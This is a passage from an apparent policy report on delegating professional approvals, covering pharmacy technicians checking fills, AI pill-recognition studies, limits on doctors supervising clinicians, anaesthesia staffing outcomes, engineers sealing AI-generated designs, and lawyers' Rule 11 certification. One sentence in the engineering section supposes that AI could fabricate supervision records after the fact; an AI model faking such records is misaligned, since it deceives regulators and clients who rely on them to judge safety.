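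The Wisconsin comparison favoured the technicians in several ways. The organisers chose pharmacies with an exemplary record of patient services, and three of the original 16 withdrew. The technicians had just passed an accuracy test that the pharmacists did not have to take. The pharmacists' baseline may also have included prescriptions that technicians were not allowed to check. The pharmacies reported their own results, and a chain-drugstore association helped to pay for the study.

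Comparing pharmacists with selected and trained technicians is fair if the law requires the same selection and training of every technician who does the final check. The evidence then supports letting trained technicians verify products, although it is of little use for judging technicians in general. It also shows little about harm, because Iowa recorded two errors affecting patient safety when pharmacists did the final check and four when technicians did, too few to compare.

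### What pharmacists did with the time

In Iowa, pharmacists' time on dispensing fell from 67.3% of the day to 48.6%, and their time on patient care rose from 15.9% to 35.1%. That is about an hour and a half more patient care in an eight-hour shift. Services per pharmacist hour, such as counselling and immunisation, rose from 2.9 to 5.2. These figures come from logs the pharmacists kept themselves.

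To free up pharmacists' time, six of the seven pharmacies added clerks or technicians, often one part-time person for 10 to 20 hours a week. Technicians also tended to report more stress. Paid services did not increase significantly, although some pharmacies earned enough from them to help cover the cost of the extra staff.

Pharmacists in other pilots also spent more of their time on patient care. In Tennessee, where 14 pharmacies took part, the share rose from 25% to 43%, according to *Optimizing Care Program Results*, a summary by the chain-drugstore association NACDS. In Wisconsin, only one pharmacy kept consistent records, and its share rose from 26% to 59%.

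None of these pilots tested whether a pharmacist could approve more prescriptions. Wisconsin's pharmacies had to state that they did not intend to cut staff, and Iowa's 2019 rules forbid reducing pharmacists' hours on site. A company that used the arrangement to give each pharmacist twice as many prescriptions would go beyond the evidence, because the pharmacist would have less time for each clinical judgement.

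### From prohibition to permission

Some pharmacists opposed tech-check-tech. *Technicians checking technicians* reported a late-1990s estimate by Grauss, a past president of the Marin County Pharmaceutical Association in California, that 600 to 700 of the state's pharmacists would have less to do. Proposals had been before the state since 1995. In 2002, Wilson found that only four of 53 American states and territories allowed tech-check-tech in any form.

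California changed its position after Peter Ambrose presented interim results from the Los Angeles study to the pharmacy board, which then voted to allow the practice in hospitals, according to Drug Topics' *California accepts 'tech-check-tech' in hospitals*. Research suggesting that pharmacists' time was more valuable on the wards, where they could prevent errors and deaths, also helped. The regulation took effect in January 2007, according to Medical Xpress' *Tech-check-tech* (2007), more than four years after the study was published.

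The Iowa Pharmacy Association began its trial with refills at small pharmacies, extended it to larger chains, and then proposed adding new prescriptions. Iowa's 2019 rules let technicians do the final check at any pharmacy that offered clinical services beyond the minimum. Wisconsin also made its pilot rules permanent. The Oregon Board of Pharmacy (2023) rules allow a pharmacist to delegate final verification to a licensed technician.

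In the most recent national count, 21 states let technicians do the final prescription check, though the permitted settings differ by state. Pharmacy Times' *Expanding tech check tech will move pharmacy into the future* attributes the count to the Pharmacy Technician Certification Board. It predates a Colorado law of June 2026 that allows supervised technicians to do the final verification (NACDS, 2026). Colorado's pharmacy board finalised the rules on 1 October, NACDS reported.

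As permission to do the final check spreads, oversight of the technicians may weaken. Iowa's 2019 rules require a pharmacist to recheck 1% of each technician's work every quarter, or 25 prescriptions if that is more. A technician who verifies 10,000 prescriptions a quarter would have 100 rechecked, compared with 500 under Wisconsin's daily 5% recheck. If her error rate rose to 1%, the sample of 100 would still contain no errors in more than a third of quarters.

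The Iowa Administrative Code's *Technician product verification* (2025), a shorter replacement rule, sets no minimum number of rechecks, although a note attached to it records a delay. Pharmacies would still have to use barcodes, forbid technicians to override them, and design and run their own quality programme. Good results may justify fewer rechecks, but a state that stops requiring them loses a way to find out if the results get worse.

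### Using AI to recognise the pills

Software may take over some of the technician's check. Researchers at the University of Michigan used images from a mail-order pharmacy to build an AI system that identifies pills from a photograph of the filled vial. It identified 98.46% of the pills correctly. A typical community pharmacy fills about 1,215 prescriptions a week, so at that rate the system would wrongly flag around 19 correct fills each week.

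*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) tested how 30 pharmacists responded to AI advice. Each compared photographs of vials with reference images, making 100 decisions without the advice and 100 with it. Half the pharmacists saw only whether the pill's colour, shape, imprint and score mark matched. The others also saw a chart of how confident the AI was. The test included extra AI errors, which lowered the AI's accuracy to 79%.

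This is how often the pharmacists made the right decision:

| Contents and AI advice | Without AI | AI without confidence chart | AI with confidence chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pills, AI advised rejecting | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong pills, AI advised accepting | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right pills, AI advised accepting | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right pills, AI advised rejecting | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

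Correct advice from the AI helped pharmacists catch wrong pills, but incorrect advice led some of them to reject the right ones. Lester and colleagues also conclude that the confidence chart protected pharmacists when the AI approved the wrong pills, but they have very little evidence for this. Each pharmacist saw only two such cases, and pharmacists made the right decision in 25 of 30 cases with the chart and 23 of 30 without it.

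Pharmacists who saw the chart were usually faster, but they were also younger, averaging 36 years old compared with 43 in the other AI group. Tsai and colleagues tracked the same pharmacists' eyes and found that those with the chart looked slightly longer at the filled vial. AI advice without the chart did not change the typical time pharmacists spent looking at the vial (0.8 seconds), but they looked longer when the advice was wrong.

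In another design, the pharmacist decides before seeing any advice, and the AI interrupts only if it disagrees. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) tested this design with 50 pharmacists. Their trust fell most when the AI wrongly challenged a correct fill, by about two points more on a 100-point scale than when the same bad advice was visible from the start. That seems a small loss of trust in exchange for an independent first look. But the paper measures trust, and pharmacists who trust a system less do not necessarily make worse decisions with it.

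These experiments do not show that AI could replace the technician. Almost a quarter of the vials contained the wrong pills, far more than a pharmacist would expect at work, and the sample deliberately favoured images the AI got wrong. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 93% of the AI's errors confused pills of the same colour and shape. People may well confuse those too, so a second check by a person could miss many of the same errors. A fairer test would give AI, technicians and pharmacists the same ordinary prescriptions with some errors planted among them.

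### Dividing other approvals

Other professions could copy the method by separating one task from the rest of the approval, measuring how well the professional does it, and testing a cheaper checker on the same kind of items. If the cheaper checker did at least as well, the regulator could let that checker handle low-risk items and extend the permission to more items as results came in, much as Utah plans to do with AI prescription renewals. The professional's actual performance is the right standard because pharmacists also miss errors.

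Product verification is unusually easy to separate from the pharmacist's other work because the prescription specifies what should be in the container, so two people can usually agree on whether a fill is wrong. An AI-written code change has no such reference. A junior colleague could confirm that the invoice totals it produces add up, but only someone who knows the rest of the system can judge whether the change is right.

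Evidence of an AI's accuracy may also go out of date sooner than evidence of a technician's, because the AI has to be tested again whenever it is updated. Wisconsin's small pharmacies took weeks or months to put one technician through an accuracy test.

A professional who successfully hands over part of the work still has to do the rest. Suppose the programmer with a hundred billing changes a day could hand over ten minutes of each 30-minute review. She could then properly approve 15 changes a day instead of ten.

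## Setting how many clinicians one doctor may supervise

When a technician checks the pills, the pharmacist still makes a clinical judgement about every prescription. A doctor who supervises other clinicians may never see most of their patients, so many US states limit how many clinicians one doctor may supervise.

The limits apply to physician assistants (PAs), who train in medicine for less time than doctors, and nurse practitioners (NPs), nurses with advanced clinical training. Both examine patients, diagnose illnesses and prescribe drugs. According to Zivian Health's *NP & PA Collaboration Law* (2026), a guide from a compliance software company, 19 states let NPs practise without a doctor from the start and 15 more let them do so after gaining experience. Most states still require PAs to have a continuing relationship with a doctor.

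### What states require

Where the law requires a doctor, the doctor and the clinician usually sign a supervision or collaboration agreement. It sets out what the clinician may do and prescribe, how to reach the doctor, and who covers when the doctor is away. It also says how often the two meet and what share of patients' charts the doctor reviews. Some states fix the minimum frequency themselves, as in these examples from Zivian Health's guide:

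| State and profession | Chart review | Meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Missouri, NPs | Every two weeks | Every two weeks |
| Tennessee, NPs and PAs | Monthly | Monthly |
| Mississippi, NPs and PAs | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Ohio, NPs | Annually | Annually |
| Idaho, PAs | None | None |

States also differ in how many clinicians one doctor may supervise. In June 2021, 15 states set no limit for PAs, according to KFF's *Physician Assistant Scope of Practice Laws* (2021). Kidd and colleagues (2024) found limits of four to ten PAs in the states that had them, although some states waived the limit in hospitals or in areas short of doctors. On 1 January 2026, California raised its limit from four PAs to eight. Before then, it allowed eight only for PAs who assessed patients at home, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett's *New California Law Will Allow Physicians to Supervise More Physician Assistants*.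 Kansas abolished its limit in April 2026.

States also count clinicians differently. Single Aim Health's *How Many NPs Can a Physician Supervise?* notes that some states count people while others count full-time equivalents, and that some count NPs and PAs together. Alabama limits the PAs under one doctor to a combined 360 working hours a week, the equivalent of nine full-time PAs. The limit used to be 160 hours.

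### Letting experienced clinicians answer for themselves

Many of the changes in 2025 and 2026 reduced supervision for experienced clinicians. The Kansas law makes PAs with 4,000 clinical hours responsible for the care they provide, according to AAPA's *Kansas Moves from ‘Supervision’ to ‘Collaboration’ and Closer to an Optimal Practice* (2026). According to the AMA's *State Advocacy Update* of 24 April 2026, Maine dropped the required agreement for PAs with more than 4,000 hours, and Virginia now lets PAs practise independently after three years in their specialty. Zivian Health reports that South Dakota set its threshold for PAs at 6,000 hours and Oklahoma set 6,240 for both professions, with an exception for the most tightly controlled prescription drugs.

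These laws let more people sign for their own work, so no doctor has to sign for more of other people's work. That option is not available for AI systems, because nobody can hold them accountable.

Some states are keeping or restoring doctors' involvement. By late April 2026, legislators had defeated bills to remove it for NPs in six states and for PAs in five. According to Zivian Health, New York was due in July 2026 to resume requiring experienced NPs to maintain a relationship with a doctor, although a form kept at the NP's workplace would be enough to document it.

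Federal funding gives states a reason to relax supervision rules. States that allow NPs full independence can get more money from a $50 billion rural health programme, according to AONL's *Rural Health Transformation program may lead to more full-practice authority states*. In Tennessee, the PA association's *2026 Legislative Update* warned that the state might have to return some of its grant unless it passed a bill giving PAs more independence.

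### How long chart review takes

Suppose a doctor supervises four clinicians who each see 20 patients a day. If she reviews 10% of the 80 charts at five minutes each, she spends 40 minutes a day on them. This is how the time changes with more clinicians or a fuller review:

| Clinicians | Patients a day | Reviewing 10% of charts | Reviewing every chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 | 40 min | 6 h 40 min |
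| 8 | 160 | 1 h 20 min | 13 h 20 min |
| 10 | 200 | 1 h 40 min | 16 h 40 min |

The percentage of charts a doctor reviews affects her workload much more than the number of clinicians she supervises, though legislators argue mostly about the number. Going from four clinicians to ten multiplies the work by two and a half, while going from 10% of charts to all of them multiplies it by ten. A doctor with five hours a day for review could read every chart for only three clinicians, or a tenth of the charts for 30.

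Chart review is only part of supervision. If ten clinicians each consult the doctor about two patients a day, at ten minutes per patient, that takes another 200 minutes. She then spends five hours a day on supervision before seeing any patients of her own.

A doctor who reviews 10% of charts reads about 40 a month for each clinician. Even if she finds no errors, the clinician could still be making an error with about 7% of patients, by the earlier sampling arithmetic.

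### Where the numbers come from

Legislators seem to have had little evidence for any particular ratio. Schreyer, Kuhn and Norton (2025) observe in *Emergency Physician Assessment of Productivity and Supervision Practices* that states often legislate on supervision although little is known about what is safe. In 2021, for example, Florida raised its limit from four physician assistants per doctor to ten, and it has no stated limit for nurse practitioners.

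Schreyer and colleagues asked emergency doctors how many PAs or NPs one doctor can safely supervise at a time. The most common answer was one if the doctor personally sees every patient. If the doctor only discusses each patient with the PA or NP, 60 of the 196 respondents said that no ratio was safe. Yet 84% thought supervision in their own workplace was safe. The figure was 63% among doctors in community hospitals who worked for contract management groups, companies that staff emergency departments.

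The survey is weak evidence for a legal limit. Fewer than 5% of the invited doctors replied, all of them belonged to one professional association, and they gave opinions rather than reported what happened to patients. An emergency department also needs closer supervision than a clinic that mostly renews blood-pressure prescriptions. But Florida's limit of ten is so far above the respondents' usual answer that it would be hard to defend for an emergency department.

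### Covering several operations at once

The closest direct test of divided attention comes from surgery. In many American hospitals, one doctor, the anaesthesiologist, oversees several operations at once while nurse anaesthetists or assistants stay with the patients. *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (Burns et al., 2022) studied 578,815 adults who had major surgery at 23 US hospitals between 2010 and 2017. It used sign-in and sign-out times to calculate the average number of operations the anaesthesiologist was covering during each patient's surgery, then matched patients on their health, type of operation and hospital.

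| Operations covered at once | Patients | Died within 30 days or had a major complication |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 247,057 | 5.06% |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 216,193 | 5.25% |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 67,010 | 5.75% |

The group in the bottom row had one more death or major complication for every 145 patients than the group in the top row. If the heavier coverage caused the difference, it harmed about 460 of the 67,010 patients in the bottom group. The odds of a bad outcome were 15% higher in that group than in the top one (95% confidence interval 9% to 21%), so chance is an unlikely explanation.

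Other explanations are harder to exclude. On days when a hospital's anaesthesiologists are stretched, it may also be short of nurses or surgeons, and matching patients does not correct for that. The outcome also includes infections and bleeding, which may have more to do with the surgery than with the anaesthetic. The journal published letters about the study from Hermanides, Schober and Avis (2023) and from Niño, Raffán and Madrid (2023), and a reply from Kheterpal, Burns and Mashour (2023), who had co-written the study. In the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist’s workload*, Kheterpal had already acknowledged that other researchers needed to replicate the findings.

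Research in intensive care gives mixed results. A French study from 2015 found that deaths during a shift doubled when a doctor had more than 14 patients instead of fewer than eight. Later research in Australia and New Zealand found no association, and a 2023 study of 29 American units also found none, according to *Infection Prevention and Control Strategies According to the Type of Multidrug-Resistant Bacteria*.

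Burns and colleagues' result is still plausible because two patients can need the anaesthesiologist at the same moment. A 2012 study found that supervision lapsed on 35% of days even when each anaesthesiologist supervised only two operations, according to AANA's *Comment Letter Responding to the Department of Health and Human Services Request*. A chart can wait until the doctor is free, so the study is less relevant to reviewing charts or AI drafts than to work that needs an immediate response.

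### What happened without supervision

AANA, the nurse anaesthetists' association, cites the 2012 study as a reason to abolish compulsory supervision. It also objects that anaesthesiologists can collect half the fee for each of up to four simultaneous operations without supervising them properly. But frequent lapses in supervision are equally a reason to give each anaesthesiologist fewer operations to supervise at once.

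The association's better evidence comes from states that have opted out of a Medicare rule requiring a doctor to supervise nurse anaesthetists. AANA's *Get the Facts Quality of Care* summarises the main studies. Dulisse and Cromwell (2010) compared opt-out states with the others across more than 481,000 hospital stays between 1999 and 2005 and found no increase in deaths or complications. Negrusa and colleagues (2016) looked at 5.7 million insurance claims and found that the risk of complications did not depend on how strictly states regulated nurse anaesthetists.

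In Becker's ASC's *ASA President Offers 6 Observations on Study of CRNAs as Sole Provider*, Alexander Hannenberg, then president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists, criticised the 2010 study for relying on a billing code that overstates how often nurse anaesthetists work alone, and for not separating complications of anaesthesia from those of surgery. The billing code problem matters a lot because counting supervised operations as unsupervised would make any real difference between the two groups look smaller.

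Anaesthesiologists cite studies in which patients did better under their supervision, and AANA criticises those studies in much the same way. It says that deaths within 30 days of an operation mostly reflect surgery and aftercare, an objection that also applies to the study by Burns and colleagues. *Be the Solution* (American Society of Anesthesiologists, 2022) reports mortality of 1.6% when anaesthesia teams included anaesthesiologist assistants and 1.7% when they included nurse anaesthetists, but this comparison does not test what happens without an anaesthesiologist. In 2014, an independent Cochrane review of six studies could not draw firm conclusions about which arrangement was safest.

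These findings are consistent with those of Burns and colleagues. A nurse anaesthetist who expects to manage alone may prepare differently from one who expects a doctor to arrive, so working unsupervised could be safer than relying on supervision that fails when it is needed. A state that wants to relax its rules might therefore do better to make experienced clinicians fully responsible than to let each doctor nominally supervise twice as many.

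The AMA, which represents doctors, says that physician-led care protects patients, but AAPA's *PA State Practice Environment* (2026) argues that each practice should decide how many PAs a doctor works with and which charts the doctor signs. Both associations have members whose income and status depend on these rules. The anaesthesia studies measured deaths and complications, not whether more people could get care. About two-thirds of rural Medicare patients get primary care from an NP or PA, so strict limits could leave some of them without a clinician.

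### Supervision for a fee

An NP or PA who wants to open a practice in a state that requires a collaborating doctor may have to hire one. Zivian Health's *Collaborating Physician Fees* explains that some states forbid doctors to charge for collaborating, while others let them take a flat fee or a percentage of the clinician's earnings. Many states allow the doctor to collaborate entirely remotely.

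A flat fee gives the doctor little reason to read the charts. Suppose she charges ten clinicians $500 a month each. Reviewing 10% of their charts would take about 35 hours a month, so she would earn about $143 an hour. If she signs the agreements and ignores the charts, she gets the same $5,000 for almost no work. Charging a percentage of the clinicians' earnings is no better, since it also pays her more when they see more patients.

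Contact between NPs and their supervising doctors can be rare even without a fee. In a survey of 1,486 NPs in North Carolina, 34.8% said their supervising doctor had never been at the same site in the previous six months, JUCM reported. These are NPs' own accounts, presented at their association's conference, and a doctor elsewhere may still answer calls and read charts. But a patient told that a doctor supervises the clinic would probably expect the doctor to be more involved.

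Regulators have mostly dealt with money and paperwork. Oklahoma's agreements must now name a backup doctor and disclose any supervision fee the NP pays. New York prohibits fee-splitting and kickbacks between NPs and collaborating doctors, according to NYSED's *Collaborative Practice with Physicians*. DecisionHealth's *Fines for lax M.D./NP collaboration warn against loose policies* (2024) describes a case in which both the NP and the doctor paid penalties. Regulators can't tell from any of these measures whether the doctor read the charts. A ratio at least limits how many clinicians one doctor can be paid to supervise.

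### Why counting AI agents would not work

Limiting the number of clinicians a doctor may supervise works only because clinicians are trained and licensed, can lose their licence or be sued for their own mistakes, and work at human speed. If each clinician sees 20 patients a day, a limit of ten clinicians is in effect a limit of 200 patients a day.

Ten AI agents could see 20,000 patients a day if each handled 2,000. Reviewing 10% of these patients' charts would take the doctor 167 hours a day. The number of agents is also arbitrary, because a company can run one program that talks to every patient or a thousand copies that each talk to a few. Doctronic's prescription chatbot in Utah could count as a single agent however many renewals it handled. Alabama's limit on hours wouldn't work either, since one program can hold many conversations at once.

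A state that wanted to limit a doctor's review work would have to cap the number of patients directly, as the federal government caps the number of Pap slides. A doctor who has 100 minutes a day for review and reviews 10% of charts would be limited to 200 patients a day, whether people or software see them.

When a doctor reviews 20 charts from ten identical copies of an AI system, all 20 test the same system, whereas 20 charts from ten clinicians include only two from each. This is an advantage of reviewing copies, but a fault in the system can affect every similar patient at once.

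The 10% share would also need rethinking. When a PA sees the patients, a licensed person has still examined the 90% whose charts the doctor doesn't read, and answers for the result. If AI saw them instead, no licensed person would have done this, so the doctor would have to review every chart at first, as in the first phase of Utah's trial. Her 100 minutes would then cover 20 patients, as many as one PA sees in a day.

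## Sealing engineering designs made by someone else

Many US states require an engineer who seals a design to have had responsible charge of the work, meaning direct control and personal supervision while it was under way. This is stricter than what is required of a doctor, who can supervise a clinician partly by reading charts after the patients have gone home.

### What the seal certifies

Each state licenses its own engineers, and the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), to which the licensing boards belong, publishes model rules for states to adopt. Under NCEES's *Model Rules* (2022), a seal certifies that the engineer did the work or had responsible charge of it. The engineer has had responsible charge only if she has met, and documented, all four of these conditions:

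1. The client asked her or her firm for the work directly.
2. She supervised its preparation and contributed to it before it was complete.
3. She reviewed the final documents.
4. She had the authority to change them, and made any changes they needed.

An engineer can thoroughly review and correct a stranger's finished design and still fail the second condition. The rule makes some sense, because drawings do not show every decision behind them. A reviewer can check that a retaining wall will hold back the soil described on the drawing, but she may not find out that the designer guessed the soil type.

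State rules describe responsible charge in more detail. Oregon Administrative Rules' *Responsible Charge* lists acts that count as evidence of it, including choosing the method of work, setting quality controls and talking to the client. The rule in the Florida Administrative Register requires the engineer to know personally what the technical staff can do. NCBELS's *Responsible Charge Rule Amendment* (2024), from North Carolina's licensing board, explains that the state dropped the word "employee" from its rule. The test is now whether the engineer had full professional knowledge and control of the work.

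Utah is more permissive. Its statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, lets an engineer seal a design by another licensed engineer or an architect after thoroughly reviewing all of it and making any necessary corrections. But if the designer has no licence, the engineer must have supervised the work.

### Plan stamping

An engineer who seals a document they neither prepared nor supervised is plan stamping. The Hawaii Board of Professional Engineers, Architects, Surveyors, and Landscape Architects' *Notice Regarding “Plan Stamping” & Consumer Resources* (2025) classifies it as misconduct, even if the design is sound.

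An engineer can be penalised for sealing just one plan. PDH-Pro's *A Tough Lesson* summarises a Kentucky case in which an engineer sealed the plan of a drafting technician who did not work under his control. He had not heard of the project until someone asked him to sign. He paid a $5,000 fine and had to take a 60-hour ethics course.

In the US Virgin Islands, a man put an engineer's seal into the template he used for all his land surveys. The engineer testified that he was not involved in the surveys and had never visited the properties. His name was misspelled on the seal. According to VI Consortium's *Engineering Board Suspends Licenses After Finding Improper Use of Professional Seal*, the man who drew the surveys told the board that "everyone does it", and the board suspended licences.

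An engineer can also be disciplined after reviewing a design. New York disciplined Thomas Reilly over renovation plans that someone else had prepared and he had reviewed and sealed. He was charged with failing to compile material that should have accompanied his review, according to *Reilly v. Board of Regents* on FindLaw.

Penalties vary widely. PDH-Pro's *Case Study* describes an engineer whom North Carolina reprimanded and fined $5,000, partly for sealing work outside his responsible charge. Oregon permanently revoked his licence for failing to supervise plans he had certified, hiding his earlier discipline and ignoring the board's questions.

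Few engineers face discipline. Florida's board renewed 41,603 licences in the year to June 2025 and issued 17 final disciplinary orders for violations of all kinds, according to figures published with Raybon (2025), in *Regulation in the AI Era*. It suspended two licences and revoked none. An engineer who sealed 50 designs a week at $100 each would earn back a $5,000 fine in one week, so the main deterrent has to be the possibility of losing a licence.

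### The Hyatt Regency walkways

The best-known American case of an engineer answering for a change he did not check is the walkway collapse at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City. In the original design, the fourth-floor walkway and the second-floor one below it hung from the same continuous steel rods. The steel fabricator found these 45-foot rods hard to make and telephoned the structural engineer, Daniel Duncan. O'Beirne's *Shop Drawings and Submittals, Part 3* recounts that Duncan agreed orally to replace each rod with two shorter ones, one running from the ceiling to the fourth-floor walkway and the other from there to the second-floor walkway.

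The change doubled the load on the fourth-floor connections, though it looks minor. For comparison, two climbers holding one rope each support only their own weight. If the lower climber holds the upper climber's legs instead, the rope carries the same total weight, but the upper climber's hands must support both people.

Nobody calculated whether the new connection could carry that load. The fabricator's detailed plans, called shop drawings, showed the two-rod arrangement. Duncan never reviewed them, although his firm's policy required it. On 17 July 1981 the connections failed, killing 114 people and injuring more than 200, according to the chronology in *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse*.

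Duncan had run the design, but the firm's owner, Jack Gillum, had sealed the drawings. Missouri disciplined both. Gillum remained responsible for the work he had delegated to Duncan. Structure magazine's *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* reports that a court upheld the finding of gross negligence against Gillum because he had sealed the drawings without ensuring that the design was sound or that anyone adequately reviewed the shop drawings.

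Engineers disagreed about how much blame an engineer takes on by sealing a design. The conduct committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) held the sealing engineer responsible for every element of the structure and recommended expelling him, but the society's board called him only "vicariously responsible" and suspended him for three years (ASCE, 2007).

An earlier check had missed the problem. After part of the atrium collapsed during construction in 1979, Gillum promised the hotel's owner a thorough check of the atrium roof's members. His firm then gave assurances that the whole atrium was safe, although a check of the roof provided little evidence about the walkways hanging below it.

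### Lawful ways to adopt a design

Engineers retire, fall ill and change firms in the middle of projects, so NCEES allows a successor engineer to assume responsible charge when the original engineer is unavailable. It applies the same procedure to standard designs that an engineer adapts to a new site and to designs sealed by an engineer from another state.

Delegated design is a separate arrangement in which a specialist engineer designs and seals a component, such as the roof trusses, and another engineer coordinates the project.

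| Route | What the adopting engineer must do | What she can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Successor engineer | All the engineering again, including design criteria, calculations and research into building codes | Drafting that accurately shows her own conclusions |
| Standard design adapted to a site | The same, for that site | The same |
| Design sealed in another state | The same under the model rules; in Utah, a thorough review and any corrections | Drafting; in Utah, also whatever engineering passes the review |
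| Delegated component | Coordinate the component with the rest of the project | The specialist's sealed design |

If a design took 40 hours of engineering and 20 of drafting, a successor might save the drafting time but would have to redo the engineering. She may work faster with the original as a guide. The model rules put the burden on her to show that she did the work.

The Texas Administrative Code's *Sealing Procedures* are more lenient about standards. Engineers may seal standards or general specifications that they have reviewed and selected, but they still take full responsibility for them.

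Delegation needs the least rework, but it can leave a gap in responsibility between the two engineers, as it did between the designer and the fabricator for the Hyatt connection. In 1985 ASCE adopted a policy that made the engineer of record, who is responsible for the whole structure, also responsible for the design of steel connections. Hoke (2011) quotes ASCE's explanation that such failures came largely from a "loss of continuity and communication" as projects moved between phases.

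A design that AI has produced from scratch does not fit any of these routes. No licensed engineer has sealed it, no previous engineer has become unavailable, and an AI system cannot seal a component as a specialist would. The engineer who seals the design must therefore have responsible charge of it in the ordinary way.

### What boards and societies say about AI

Licensing boards and engineering societies agree that AI is a tool and that the engineer answers for what it produces. ASCE (2024) said that AI cannot replace a licensed engineer's professional judgement. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) told engineers to review AI outputs for completeness and accuracy, and concluded that the existing rules were adequate. *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of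 Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), from Alberta's regulator APEGA, advised engineers to treat AI results like those from software, calculators or lookup tables.

Comparing AI to a calculator is right about responsibility but a poor guide to how much checking is needed, because a calculator can't make design errors such as leaving a guardrail off a drawing. Raybon, who directs Florida's board, was less confident than the Texas board and asked whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" something an algorithm produced.

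The ethics board of NSPE, the engineers' society, came closest to answering that question in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, which considers a hypothetical engineer who used AI for two jobs for the same client. The first was a report on groundwater at a site she had observed for over a year. She gave the AI her information, refined the draft with further prompts, and checked the key facts against journal articles. The board decided that the report had remained under her direction and control, but faulted her for uploading the client's data without permission and for omitting citations.

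The second job was a set of plans to change the site's groundwater infrastructure, made with a tool she had never used before. She gave the plans a cursory review and adjusted a few elements. The client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The board ruled that she had failed to maintain responsible charge and that sealing the plans was unethical.

In both jobs the AI wrote the first draft and the engineer reviewed it afterward, but only one passed, because she checked it more thoroughly. This is hard to reconcile with NSPE's position that reviewing finished drawings is not enough. The most likely explanation is that an engineer who supplies the data, sets the constraints and challenges the drafts is taking part in the design.

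Other guidance is more specific about checking:

- NCEES adopted a position in 2025 that engineers must perform independent checks of AI outputs before using them. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) passed it on to licensees but noted that it was not Idaho law.
- North Carolina's board, in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), requires the engineer to oversee all the data that goes in and to be capable of reproducing the output without AI.
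- PEGNL's *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026), from the regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, tells engineers to test a tool on problems with known answers. It also requires them to tell clients when AI has materially influenced the work, whereas NSPE found no general duty to disclose.

North Carolina's test is the most demanding. It requires an engineer to be able to reproduce a result, but not to do so every time. None of the Texas, Alberta and North Carolina documents limits how many AI-assisted designs one engineer may seal.

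### Fifty AI designs a week

Suppose an engineer receives 50 small AI-generated structural designs and has 25 hours that week to review them, or half an hour each. Whether she may seal any of them depends first on where they came from. If a property developer generated the designs and brought them to her complete, she had no part in preparing them, so under the model rules she may not seal them as they stand, however carefully she reviews them.

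If the engineer's own firm runs the AI, she can set the loads, codes and constraints before it starts. Assuming that takes 20 minutes, her own calculations take an hour, and reviewing and correcting the drawings takes 40 minutes, each design takes two hours. At that rate she can seal 12 a week. All 50 would take 100 hours.

She can seal more designs if they are alike. If all 50 are for the same solar-panel mounting on different houses, she might spend five hours a week maintaining the standard design and testing the software, and half an hour checking each house. She could then seal 40. But that half hour has to include checking the actual condition of the roof. According to a disciplinary order from the State of Minnesota, an engineer drew up solar plans for a house from photographs, without visiting it.

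If anyone complains, she will need evidence of what she did. The New Jersey Administrative Code requires engineers to keep whatever records are reasonably necessary to establish that they supervised the work. For an AI-generated design, these would be the most useful:

| What she has to prove | Record |
|---|---|
| The client came to her or her firm | The dated request or contract |
| She directed the design | Her written loads, codes and constraints, dated before the first draft |
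| The inputs were right | The site survey and soil report, with a note of how she verified them |
| She challenged the drafts | Rejected versions, her corrections and her reasons |
| She could reproduce the result | Calculations she made without the AI |
| The tool suited the job | Its name and version, and its results on problems with known answers |

AI could fake most of these records after the fact, just as it could fake audit workpapers. The most convincing records are therefore ones that someone outside the firm also holds, such as an email asking the client about a load.

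### Early control or a fresh check

The case for requiring early control is that a design's most important decisions are made first, when they cost least to change. Once the drawings are finished and the contractor is waiting, a reviewer who doubts the foundations is under pressure to accept them. She may also think only about what the drawings contain. In NSPE's case, the client found that safety features were missing, which the engineer had not noticed in her quick review.

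However, an engineer can direct a design from the start and still supervise it loosely. Gillum's firm had designed the Hyatt walkways itself. An outside engineer who calculated the load on the changed connection would have found that the change had doubled it. An outsider is also less likely to share the designers' assumptions.

This is a good argument for rechecking, but only for the kind a successor engineer does, which starts from the site and the client's needs and repeats the calculations. Only reading the drawings is a much weaker check. Utah accepts a thorough review in place of supervision, but in that case a licensed designer has already taken responsibility for the work.

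Firms can combine the two safeguards. Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Professional Work* (2025) reminds engineers in British Columbia that its requirements for direct supervision and independent review still apply when they use AI. This need not reduce capacity much. Two engineers working separately, each spending two hours per design, can seal 25 designs a week between them. If one instead sets the constraints and reviews the drawings while the other does the calculations independently, they can still complete 25, though resolving disagreements will take extra time.

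## Certifying AI use in court filings

American lawyers may sign briefs that they neither wrote nor directed, whereas an engineer who sealed a design on those terms would be plan stamping. A lawyer who signs a brief takes responsibility for its contentions. *Cassata v Michael Macrina Architect, P.C* (Kevins, 2026), a New York judge's decision about invented citations, quotes a bar association's opinion that a signature on a brief "is not a representation of authorship".

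In federal civil cases, the certification requirement comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. In the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, anyone who presents a paper to the court certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that it has no improper purpose and that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing the law. They also certify that its factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to have it after investigation. The rule also covers people who represent themselves.

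A lawyer can make an honest mistake without breaking Rule 11. But a lawyer who cites a case that doesn't exist almost certainly didn't make the reasonable inquiry the rule requires, because looking up the case would have revealed the problem.

### How invented citations reach a court

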